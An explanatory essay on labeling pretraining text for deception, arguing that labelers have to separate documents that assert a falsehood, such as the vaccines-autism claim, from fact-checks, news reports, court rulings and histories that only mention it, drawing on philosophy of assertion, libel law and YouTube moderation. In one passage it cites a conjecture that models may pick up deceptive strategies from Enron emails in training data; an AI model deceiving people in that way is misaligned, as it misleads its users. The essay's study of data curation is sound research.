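# Quoted, Reported and Debunked Falsehoods: Can Deception Labelers Tell Them from Asserted Ones?

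## What is a deception labeler, and why do documents that mention falsehoods trouble it?

A deception labeler is a person, a trained classifier or a prompted language model that marks text as false, deceptive or neither, so that developers can decide what to do with the text before training a new language model on it. Some of its hardest cases are documents that contain a falsehood without endorsing it. A fact-checker has to repeat a claim to refute it, and a reporter who covers a dishonest speech has to quote from it. A labeler that reacts to the claim alone will mark these documents along with the propaganda, and developers who delete everything it marks will lose the corrections too.

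### From web pages to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The program doesn't check whether the text is true, so a sentence that appears often enough becomes likely, whether it gives the boiling point of water or claims that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

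Most of the corpus comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the process in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted these by topic and quality, and web pages supplied about three quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the training mix. None of these steps tests whether a page is true. The closest is the quality score, which measures how much a page resembles a collection of chat transcripts and explanatory answers.

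Other developers' filters have similar targets. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight kinds, including word lists, blocklists of web addresses and toxicity classifiers. None of the eight targets falsehood, though one is only a developer's statement that it follows an internal safety policy, which could cover anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data and promises to detect other "individual harms" in future. So as far as the public record shows, labeling a whole pretraining corpus for deception is mostly a proposal.

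*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides some motivation for this proposal. It contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. Those models are now old and their scores are no guide to present systems, but pretraining still rewards likely text.

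A different worry concerns lying. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) points to the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed amid fraud, which make up about 0.16% of a well-known public corpus called the Pile. Models may have picked up deceptive strategies from them, the paper suggests. This is a conjecture, offered as a research opportunity. (Most of any company's email is meetings and lunch, so even here a labeler would have some sorting to do.)

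Once a passage has a label, developers have several options:

- They can remove it, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of keeping hazardous biology out of openly released models, where a blocklist took out 8.42% of pretraining documents.
- They can tag it, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did by inserting a marker into harmful text so that the model could learn to recognise such text and steer away from producing it.
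- They can mask it, which for Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, meant leaving the document in place while cancelling the training signal from the marked tokens, or swapping those tokens for a blank.
- They can rewrite it: Maini and colleagues had a language model turn a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.

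Strictly, a filter is the first option, a rule that removes documents or passages based on a label. The distinction between labeler and filter matters because the harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. If a fact-check is mislabeled as deceptive, removal deprives the model of the whole document. A tag keeps the document but teaches the model to treat it as suspect, while a rewrite that adds context may do little harm because the document already has plenty. Even when the label is right, removal is not obviously the best use of it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones.

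### Two kinds of error

Suppose the labeler should flag documents that assert a falsehood, meaning that they present it as true in their own voice. A false positive is then a flagged document that only mentions the falsehood, and a false negative is an unflagged document that asserts it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) count errors the same way in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, which studies people who rebut hate and misinformation online. Their false positives are rebuttals that a model classifies as misinformation.

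A labeler's precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved the flag, and its recall is the share of deserving documents that it flagged. Suppose that 100 documents contain a false claim, which 40 of them assert and 60 only mention. If the labeler flags 36 of the 40 and, by mistake, 14 of the 60, its recall is 36/40, or 90%, and its precision is 36/50, or 72%. Now suppose that only 10 of another 100 documents assert the claim. At the same error rates, the labeler flags 9 of the 10 and 21 of the 90. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 9/30, so a filter would wrongly discard seven in ten of the documents it removes. Precision fell only because the mix of documents changed, so a labeler's error rates mean little unless we also know how much of the web asserts a given falsehood and how much merely mentions it.

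People who build safety filters tend to favour recall. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately over-filtered to keep false negatives down. Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers and took the higher of the two harm scores, for the same reason. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if developers lower its threshold, trading precision for recall, and have enough computing power for pretraining. This trade seems sensible for hazardous biology, since losing a few innocent pages about cell culture does a model little harm. It looks much worse for deception, because the innocent pages closest to a false claim are very often the ones that explain what is wrong with it.

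Some evidence on how existing filters handle innocent pages comes from a study of offensive language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and had two annotators judge 500 of them. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence that automated systems marked for removal was a piece of music history about a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s. The 88.5% is not an error rate for the whole web, because the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the two annotators agreed only moderately. But the mechanism would carry over to deception labeling, because a word list matches a word regardless of who uses it or why.

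Developers can do better than that. When the *Olmo 3* team wanted to remove private information from its academic PDFs, it found that it had to take the type of document into account. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement should be removed. The team used language models to look for personal details and identify the type of document, then wrote rules that combined the answers. A deception labeler faces the same sort of problem with false claims.

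### False, lying and deceptive

The term "deceptive text" conflates several properties, including falsity and lying, that can occur separately. A claim is false when the world is not as the claim describes it, whereas lying is something a speaker does. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement was true. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons it does not have says something false without lying.

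Finally, a document is deceptive if its author means to leave readers with a false belief, even if every sentence is true. The encyclopedia's example is a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She replies truthfully that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she and her ex had a date the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A web page could do the same with vaccines by truthfully stating only that autism diagnoses and the number of recommended childhood shots rose over the same decades.

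The evidence suggests that labelers would struggle to pick out lies directly. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive when it went against the writer's belief. Their work extended the German corpus from *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), which contains 643 deceptive and 388 honest texts from 164 participants. Every method they tried, from simple classifiers to large language models, performed near chance. The language models labeled most texts honest, and their stated reasons often relied on whether the content was factually correct rather than whether the writer believed it.

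These were short arguments written on request, with little at stake, and a real fraudster might leave more traces. But the experimenters at least had the writers' own reports of what they believed, which nobody has for billions of web pages. So instead of detecting lies, a labeler at that scale will usually have to settle for judging whether a claim is false and whether the document asserts it.

### One claim in six documents

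The claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, is false. The World Health Organization reported that its expert committee on vaccine safety had again found no causal link (WHO, 2025). According to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, the committee reviewed 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025, and had reached similar conclusions about vaccine ingredients in 2002, 2004 and 2012.

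Now imagine six documents that contain the words "vaccines cause autism":

- A campaigner's blog: "Vaccines cause autism, and the doctors know it."
- A fact-check: "The senator said that vaccines cause autism. They do not."
- A news report: "'Vaccines cause autism,' the candidate told a crowd on Friday."
- A court ruling: "Petitioners contend that vaccines cause autism. They have not proved it."
- A history of the affair: "By then, thousands of parents believed that vaccines cause autism."
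- A record of a medical consultation, in which a patient says "I'm putting off the shots, because vaccines cause autism" and the doctor explains that they don't.

Three labelers check the pile. The first is a keyword rule that flags any document containing the phrase. The second is a true-or-false checker that compares a document's claims with a trusted reference. The third is a careful human reader.

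| Document | Keyword rule | True-or-false checker | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's blog | Flag | False | Asserts the claim |
| Fact-check | Flag | False for the senator's claim, true for the reply | Mentions it in order to refute it |
| News report | Flag | False for the quotation alone, true for "the candidate told a crowd" that it is so | Mentions it and takes no side |
| Court ruling | Flag | False for the claim alone, true for "petitioners contend" it | Mentions it and finds it unproved |
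| History | Flag | False for the claim alone, true for "parents believed" it | Mentions it as something people believed |
| Consultation | Flag | False for the patient, true for the doctor | The patient asserts it, the document does not |

The keyword rule flags six documents, only one of them correctly. Its recall on this pile is perfect, but only because the campaigner happened to use the expected words. If the campaigner had instead written "my son stopped talking the week after his jabs, and we all know why", the rule would have missed the blog post and still flagged the other five documents.

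The table shows where the true-or-false checker runs into trouble. Before it can check a claim, an earlier step has to decide what the document claims. If that step strips out "petitioners contend" and "parents believed", the checker finds a falsehood in all six documents. If it keeps those words, the news report, the ruling and the history pass. The checker therefore depends on the earlier step, which still has to separate the falsehoods a document asserts from those it only mentions.

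It also needs a stable reference. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. A checker that relied on the agency could then have started passing the blog and marking down the fact-check.

The careful reader flags only the blog. Even this reader cannot tell whether the campaigner is lying, because someone who sincerely believes the claim would write much the same post.

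Real documents are messier than invented one-line examples. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) fact-checked the US health secretary's statements on Lyme disease, a respiratory virus, the COVID-19 pandemic and autism for FactCheck.org. Such an article can easily contain more false claims than the average campaigner's post, so a labeler that scored documents by counting false claims might rate the fact-check as more deceptive. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*, from the same month, reports that President Trump publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism cases. It adds that the health secretary has produced no evidence for a link, and the headline calls the president's changes to childhood vaccination "baseless". Unlike the invented news report, this one doesn't stay neutral.

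The two main questions are whether labelers can separate the blog from the other five documents quickly and cheaply enough to do it for the whole web, and, if they can't, what a model loses when a filter removes all six.

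## What separates asserting a falsehood from mentioning one?

The careful reader picked out the campaigner's blog without following any stated rule. Instructions for a labeler would have to specify what the campaigner does with the words "vaccines cause autism" that the other five writers don't. Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using words and mentioning them. This distinction is close to what a labeler needs, but it fails on some very common kinds of sentence.

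### Using words and mentioning them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the distinction with the name "Jim". Someone who writes "Jim went to Paris" is using the name to talk about a person, while someone who writes "'Jim' has three letters" is mentioning the name to talk about the word itself. Replacing a mentioned word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. For example, "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but "'Unmarried man' has eight letters" is false.

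Two logicians took an extreme view of quotation. Alfred Tarski wrote in 1933 that we may treat an expression in quotation marks as a single word, a name whose parts have no meaning of their own. W. V. Quine wrote in 1940 that in "'Cicero' has six letters", the Roman's name matters no more to the statement than the verb "let" inside "letters". Philosophers have raised many objections to this theory (for one, people understand quotations of symbols they have never seen before, which isn't how most names work), and they still disagree about how to define mention. But the theory is appealing for labeling, because if a fact-checker who puts "vaccines cause autism" in quotation marks is talking about a string of words, she hasn't made any claim about vaccines.

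In the sentence "She said the vaccine is dangerous," the words "the vaccine is dangerous" have their ordinary meanings and convey what she said. The report would still be accurate with "the jab" in place of "the vaccine," so it isn't about her exact words. By the strict distinction between use and mention, the writer is using the words. But the writer hasn't asserted that the vaccine is dangerous, so a labeler that flagged every use of a false claim would wrongly flag the sentence. A labeler that ignored every mention would miss cases like "The sentence 'vaccines cause autism' is true," where the writer strictly mentions the false sentence but endorses it as firmly as someone who asserts it directly.

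Researchers who work on automated moderation have broadened the term "mention" to cover including a claim in a text without asserting it. Gligorić and colleagues start from a definition about the properties of words but also count attributed language as mention. One of their examples is "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate," which disputes a claim rather than describing words. The broad sense also fits online arguments, where people often leave out quotation marks. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and rebuttals, the longest run of words that a rebuttal shared with its target averaged only 3.44 words, so a labeler that looked for whole sentences in quotation marks would miss many rebuttals.

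Gligorić and colleagues separate their distinction between using and mentioning words from the question of whether a speaker is committed to a claim's truth. They point out that harmful language often comes as a question or an insinuation, and that people can use words without committing themselves to anything. This is a good reason to rely on use and mention alone for hate speech, since a slur can wound in a question or an order, where the speaker asserts nothing. For falsehoods, though, it seems to me that we also need to consider whether the speaker is committed to the claim's truth.

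 A labeler of false claims has to know who, if anyone, has vouched for the claim.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a thought, roughly the content a sentence expresses, from the act of asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this expresses the thought that it is raining without asserting it. Similarly, an epidemiologist might write "If vaccines caused autism, vaccinated children would have it more often," expressing the false thought in order to argue against it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce likewise observed that people can affirm, deny or doubt the same proposition, or ask whether it is true.

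Peirce also held that assertion adds liability to social penalties if the claim proves false and the speaker has no good excuse. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, splits this responsibility into two parts. One is accountability, which means that others may fairly criticise the speaker if the claim is false. The other is a duty to answer challenges such as "How do you know?" by giving grounds or pointing to someone whose word he relied on. If he can do neither, he should take the claim back.

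A speaker can take on either of the two parts without the other. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a work dinner says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together. He can dismiss the question "How do you know?" because he was only guessing, but the others may still blame him if he knew of an innocent reason for their absence. In another, someone agrees to argue, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that eating children is commendable. She has to defend the thesis, but nobody can fairly blame her for saying something false. Neither speaker has made an assertion, even though they aren't quoting anyone.

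Marsili adds another condition in response to the philosopher Peter Pagin. Suppose someone announces, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." The speaker has accepted the responsibilities but hasn't quite said that Socrates never existed, and the announcement could be accurate even if Socrates did exist. Marsili therefore defines asserting a claim as uttering words with that content, presenting the content as true and thereby taking on both responsibilities.

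This account suits a labeler because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. The campaigner is answerable for the claim about vaccines whether he is lying or sincere. The account also supplies a rough test, which is whether the speaker can fairly be asked, "How do you know that vaccines cause autism?" The campaigner can. The news reporter can reply that the claim was the candidate's, though it would be fair to ask how the reporter knows the candidate said it. A blogger who writes "Vaccines cause autism, as Dr Smith has shown" is in the campaigner's position. She can refer the question to Dr Smith, but she is still answerable for the claim because she asserted it.

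The definition is too strict for labeling in one respect. Marsili excludes claims that a speaker implies or takes for granted, because assertion is normally explicit. But a campaigner who writes "The ministry regrets hiding the harm that vaccines do" has committed himself to the claim that vaccines do harm, and a labeler should count that. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023) describes the same technique used against misinformation. Someone can answer vaccine misinformation by writing "we owe the overwhelming safety of vaccines to this ground-breaking discovery", which takes for granted that the misinformation is false.

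### Whose position do the words express?

Words sometimes commit someone other than the person who produces them. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles: the animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. When a clerk reads a deposition aloud in court, the clerk is only the animator, and the witness is the principal. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the politician is committed to what it says, even if a speechwriter wrote it.

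A deception labeler is looking for the principal. Goffman's term "author" is confusing here, because people who label documents normally use it for whoever wrote the document, who may or may not be the principal of a given sentence. An agency may write a company's press release and a hundred websites may publish it, but the claims in it commit the company. Whether they also commit a website depends on how its editors present them.

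Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, lists a fourth role from Goffman's account, the figure, which is a character the speaker depicts. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the scheme to a story in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband, Don. Ann is the animator of the quoted phrase, but Don is its author, and she holds him accountable for it in her story. She also takes a stance on what he did by saying it. A fact-checker does much the same when quoting a senator, so a labeler can't assume that someone who repeats a claim is either endorsing it or staying neutral.

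Goffman also noticed that speakers can be nested inside one another. "I think that I said I once lived that sort of life" involves the person talking now, the same person talking earlier, and a still earlier self. A writer can nest other people in the same way. In "The senator said her doctor had told her that vaccines cause autism", the senator and the doctor are both nested sources, people inside a text to whom the writer attributes something. The doctor, as reported, is committed to the claim that vaccines cause autism. The senator is committed only to the claim that her doctor told her this, and the writer only to the claim that the senator said so.

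### Quotation marks, verbs and irony

A writer can report the senator's remark in three ways:

- Direct quotation: The senator said, "Vaccines cause autism."
- Indirect quotation: The senator said that vaccines cause autism.
- Mixed quotation: The senator said that vaccines "cause autism".

The writer vouches for the senator's words in direct quotation, for their content in indirect quotation, and for some of both in mixed quotation. None of the three commits the writer to the claim about vaccines. Even the commitment to wording is fairly loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone writing in English can correctly report that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", although Kant wrote in German.

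So quotation marks are useful but unreliable evidence. Writers can leave them out, as in "Cats is a noun", an example from the philosopher Paul Saka. *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Saka concludes that in a language without quotation marks, readers could tell use from mention only by context and the speaker's intentions. Writers also put quotation marks around words they are not attributing to anyone in particular. Some do it for emphasis, as on a shoebox packet that reads "Do not 'eat'!" Others do it to distance themselves from a word. A campaigner who writes about "the 'safe' vaccine" is using quotation marks to assert that the vaccine is unsafe.

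A labeler can often learn more from the choice of verb. "The senator said that vaccines cause autism" doesn't commit the writer to the claim, but "The senator revealed that vaccines cause autism" does. Linguists call verbs such as "know", "realise" and "reveal" factive, because a writer who uses them normally takes the claim that follows for granted. The standard test is to negate the sentence and check whether it still implies the claim. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" and "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew" both imply that she drank it. Likewise, "The senator doesn't know that vaccines cause autism" commits the writer to the claim, while "The senator didn't say that vaccines cause autism" does not. "Claimed", "contended" and "believed" behave like "said", although writers often use "claimed" to hint at doubt.

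One word can therefore change the right label. The historian in the earlier example wrote that thousands of parents "believed" that vaccines cause autism. If she had written "realised", she would have endorsed the claim, but a keyword rule would treat both sentences the same. A list of factive verbs wouldn't settle every case either, because people write "Everyone knew that the Sun went round the Earth" to convey how certain everyone was. The verb's subject also matters. A writer who says "I think that vaccines cause autism" is making a softened assertion, whereas "Parents think that vaccines cause autism" commits only the parents to the claim.

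When a writer uses negation, a labeler has to check what the writer is denying. The fact-checker's "They do not" denies the claim itself, while the judge's "They have not proved it" denies only that the petitioners have made their case. A judge could write that about a claim that later turned out to be true. A label for a source's commitment therefore needs at least three values: committed to the claim's truth, committed to its falsity, and uncommitted.

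Irony can reverse a writer's commitment to a claim without quotation marks, a reporting verb or negation, as in an online comment that reads "Sure, vaccines cause autism, and umbrellas cause rain." Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, explained irony as a kind of mention in which the speaker echoes a thought, attributes it to someone else or to people in general, and signals a mocking or critical attitude to it. Someone who says "It's lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing what everybody had hoped for.

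Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue in *Irony and relevance* that a speaker can always echo a common hope, but can echo an unusual opinion only if the audience knows of someone who holds it. If John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary remarks, "John was certainly knocked out early," the irony fails unless somebody had expected or wanted him to lose. The comment about umbrellas likewise relies on readers knowing that some people blame vaccines for autism, and a labeler that receives it without the rest of the thread may have less evidence that it is ironic. Irony also comes in degrees. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony keeps repeating that Brutus is an honourable man, with more irony each time, so his commitment to the same statement changes.

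The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no mark could appear on all assertions and nowhere else, because liars, jokers and actors would use it too. An actor playing the campaigner would speak the mark along with the rest of the line. Some philosophers dispute the argument as a point about conventions, but it is a fair warning against building a labeler from a list of words and punctuation.

### One claim, several sources

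A labeler can distinguish these cases by recording whether a claim is true separately from each source's commitment to it. The table does this for the claim that vaccines cause autism, using the earlier quotations from the six documents.

| Document | Truth of the claim | Author's commitment | Nested source's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's blog | False | Committed to its truth | Doctors: committed to its truth, according to the campaigner |
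| Fact-check | False | Committed to its falsity | Senator: committed to its truth |
| News report | False | Uncommitted | Candidate: committed to its truth |
| Court ruling | False | Uncommitted | Petitioners: committed to its truth |
| History | False | Uncommitted | Parents: committed to its truth |
| Consultation | False | Uncommitted | Patient: committed to its truth; doctor: committed to its falsity |

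The claim is false in every row, but the documents differ in whether the author is committed to its truth. The careful reader in effect flagged a document when the claim was false and the author was committed to it, and only the blog meets both conditions.

That rule doesn't use the last column, but leaving the column out would be risky. The candidate in the news report is plainly committed to the claim, and a labeler with nowhere to record that commitment may assign it to the reporter. The column also helps reveal a second falsehood in the blog, where the campaigner misrepresents what doctors think by writing that "the doctors know it".

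A sceptic could object that all of these documents assert something, so none of them merely mentions things. The news reporter asserts that the candidate told a crowd on Friday that vaccines cause autism. If a report of a speech is itself an assertion, sorting documents into those that assert and those that mention looks hopeless.

The objection is correct about documents, but it doesn't affect a label that applies to a particular claim and a particular source. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) uses a corpus called FactBank, which records commitments this way. The paper gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer is committed to the claim that the company said this, but only the company is committed to the claim that it is phasing out the routers. Similarly, the reporter in the news report asserts a claim about a speech and mentions a claim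 about vaccines, and each claim needs its own row in the table.

Separate rows also let a labeler catch fabricated quotations. Suppose the candidate never mentioned vaccines and the reporter made the quotation up. The reporter still takes no position on whether vaccines cause autism, but has asserted a falsehood about the candidate. A labeler that excused everything after the word "said" would pass the article, and so would a checker that consulted only medical evidence. A checker would need a record of the speech to detect the fabrication.

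A developer who wants one label per document has to choose a rule for combining the rows. The simplest rule flags any document whose author is committed to at least one false claim, but then a long, careful history of the vaccine scare with one wrong date would get the same label as the campaigner's blog.

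## Which documents fall between asserting and mentioning?

The author's position is mostly clear in the six vaccine documents. Many real authors are less clear. Some print a lie without comment, some ask leading questions, and some pass on other people's words with no framing. For each of these documents, a labeler has to decide whether the author has taken responsibility for the false claim and whether the document contains another falsehood, such as a made-up account of who said what. Judges and content moderators have faced similar problems for years, with damages and suspensions at stake. Their answers are useful for comparison, though some would make bad labels.

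### A lie reported without comment

The reporter who quoted the candidate on vaccines without adding a correction may have done poor journalism but took no position on the claim, so "uncommitted" is still the defensible label for the reporter.

Under American libel law, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it. The Digital Media Law Project warns website owners that they "step into the shoes" of the people they quote. The rule suits libel law because it is about harm, and a false accusation of bribery can ruin a politician even if the newspaper that prints it doesn't believe it. But a court can apply the rule without deciding whether the newspaper endorsed the accusation.

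A federal appeals court made an exception in *Edwards v National Audubon Society* (1977). The Society, which opposed the pesticide DDT, had claimed in an article that scientists who used its bird counts to defend pesticides were being paid to lie. A New York Times reporter got the Society to name some of these scientists, asked them for comment, and reported the charge together with their denials. Three of them sued. The court sided with the newspaper because the accusation was newsworthy coming from a prominent organisation, whatever the reporter privately thought of it. A publisher loses this protection, called neutral reportage, if it agrees with the charge or deliberately distorts it to launch an attack of its own. It then "assumes responsibility for the underlying accusation". A labeler needs very nearly the same distinction between reporting a charge and making it.

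Sosner and Freeman (2018), in *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*, defend the exception by separating whether a repeated accusation is true (the "core") from whether the person it is attributed to made it (the "husk"). A labeler's table already has a separate row for each.

Many courts have refused to adopt the exception; a 2006 survey that Sosner and Freeman cite counted 17 jurisdictions with some version of it and 13 that rejected it. In the Superior Court of Delaware's *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), Judge Eric Davis applied New York law to Fox broadcasts that accused the voting-machine company Dominion of rigging the 2020 presidential election. Fox argued that it had neutrally reported newsworthy allegations. Davis held that this defence was unavailable under binding New York precedent, and that it would have failed anyway because Fox left out extensive evidence against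 the allegations. The Supreme Court, New York County, dismissed the same defence in *Smartmatic USA Corp. v Fox Corp* (2025), a suit by another voting-machine company. In India, however, a high court held that a reporter was not criminally liable for publishing a police officer's statement, according to LiveLaw's *News Reporter Publishing Report Based On Police Officer's Statement Not Liable* (2026).

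The American rules can produce odd results. In a Pennsylvania case that Sosner and Freeman describe, a newspaper quoted a councillor's slurs about two colleagues, some made inside the council chamber and some just outside it. The state's supreme court rejected neutral reportage in 2004. The paper could still claim protection for reporting an official meeting, but that covered only the slurs made inside the chamber. A labeler should give both sets the same label, because the newspaper took the same attitude to both.

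Corrections can also count against a reporter in a libel suit. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A reporter who adds that there is no evidence for an accusation may therefore give the plaintiff evidence. The same sentence is one of the best signs to a labeler that the reporter does not endorse the accusation.

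### YouTube and the uncommented clip

YouTube's moderators have treated corrections more sensibly, but have sometimes required them. In March 2022 the platform suspended The Hill, a political news outlet, for seven days over two videos. Soave (2022), in *YouTube Won't Distinguish Between Misinformation and Reporting, So It Suspended My Channel*, explains that one was raw footage of a speech in which Donald Trump made false claims about the 2020 election. The other was a segment of the outlet's morning show, which Soave co-hosted, and included a clip of Trump blaming Russia's invasion of Ukraine on a "rigged election". The hosts criticised Trump but did not correct that claim. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, YouTube replied that the videos did not have enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context.

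The other host, Grim (2022), wrote in The Intercept that it was absurd to think viewers could have taken the segment as support for Trump's claim, since the hosts had described him as a fraudster and a madman. This is good evidence that they weren't endorsing him, but describing him that way isn't quite denying his claim, because people can despise a politician and still think he is right about something. The best label for the hosts is "uncommitted", so the segment doesn't count as asserting the claim.

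The raw speech is harder to label because Trump asserts the claim and The Hill does not, but only Trump speaks in the video. A transcript that opens with his name and the occasion at least attributes the words to him, so it should pass under the rule of flagging only what the author asserts. Without that heading, the text would be a false first-person claim with no sign that anyone was reporting it, and a labeler would have good reason to flag it.

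YouTube also applied its rule to people documenting the falsehood. GigaLaw's *YouTube Removes Trump Clip Posted by January 6 House Committee* reported that YouTube took down a clip posted by the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol because the clip showed Trump's lies without the required context.

In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections. YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* mentions tens of thousands of removals under the old policy and says the policy risked restricting political speech without meaningfully reducing violence. YouTube later gave channels banned under its retired election and COVID-19 rules a chance to return, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. But dropping one ban did not settle how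 moderators should treat reports of claims that are still banned.

YouTube still looks for context in those cases. In its example, a video in which someone claims that vaccines contain microchips is more likely to stay up if it also shows a critic saying the claim is false. YouTube now allows more footage without commentary. Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that in December 2025 the company added public-interest material, such as campaign speeches and parliamentary proceedings, to the exceptions in several of its policies. YouTube applies the exception at its discretion, but it might well have covered the speech that got The Hill suspended.

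The location of the context also matters. YouTube may disregard a correction in a pinned comment, and for the most harmful kinds of content it requires context in the video or audio itself, partly because people embed videos on other sites. Labelers should be equally strict, because if a web page attributes a claim in a sidebar and the training text contains only the main column, the model is trained on the claim without its attribution.

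### Leading questions and interviews

People who say they are "just asking questions" often assert something while they ask. "Do vaccines cause autism?" doesn't presuppose an answer, and many pages with that title answer no. "Why is the ministry hiding the data that links vaccines to autism?" presupposes that such data exist. A labeler can check what would have to be true for a question to make sense, and then treat the questioner as committed to that.

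In one of the Fox broadcasts, Maria Bartiromo told a guest, the lawyer Sidney Powell, "I know that there were voting irregularities. Tell me about that." By saying "I know," Bartiromo committed herself to the irregularities before Powell answered. Davis concluded that viewers would think she accepted that evidence existed and was asking what it was. He contrasts this with an earlier case, in which an NBCUniversal broadcast included a question about how a congressman had kept a committee post ("How does that stay a thing?"). A court found that question too imprecise to state a fact.

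Labelers should treat hedges with the same care. The host Lou Dobbs said something looked "like it maybe" was the end of a long effort to overthrow the president, but added that he wasn't suggesting it was. Moments later he said it looked like exactly that. Davis gave the disclaimer little weight because the rest of the passage contradicted it.

Each turn in an interview has its own speaker, so a labeler should record the guest's and host's commitments separately. A host can adopt a guest's claims in a few words. After Powell alleged that Dominion's technology had been created to alter votes in Venezuela, Dobbs replied, "Well, that's straightforward." He told another guest, Rudolph Giuliani, that he was glad Giuliani was "pursuing what is the truth". A labeler should mark Dobbs as committed to their claims, even though he opened Powell's interview by mentioning Dominion's denial. Replying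 "Go on" or "What happened next?" would not have committed him.

Davis's task in the Superior Court of Delaware was to decide whether the broadcasts stated facts or opinions, not to measure endorsement. He held that a publisher is normally responsible for a quotation even without endorsing it. His ruling therefore doesn't show how a labeler should treat a silent host, but the remarks he picked out are still useful examples of how people endorse a claim without repeating it.

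### Insinuation and false balance

A writer can also insinuate something with an accurate quotation. Imagine an article about a boy's autism diagnosis that ends with his mother's words, "He was fine until his shots." The writer has asserted only that she said this. But if nothing else in the article is about vaccines, the writer probably ended with the quotation so that readers would conclude that the shots caused his autism. A labeler could defensibly mark the writer as committed by implication, with less confidence than for an outright statement. In a long profile of the family that also gives the doctor's view, the same quotation may be there only to show how the mother sees things, and "uncommitted" would be fairer.

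When New York judges decide whether a passage states a fact, they consider the impression it would make on a reasonable reader as well as its literal words. They can also hold someone liable for an opinion that implies undisclosed facts. YouTube's rule is narrower, perhaps because moderators have less time than judges. Its *Elections misinformation policies* ban doctored footage, but the ban usually doesn't cover clips that are only taken out of context.

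*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out that platform rules often depend on a poster's intent, which neither people nor software can reliably infer from a short text. A labeler should therefore be able to answer "unclear" for insinuations, since forcing a choice would hide disagreement among readers.

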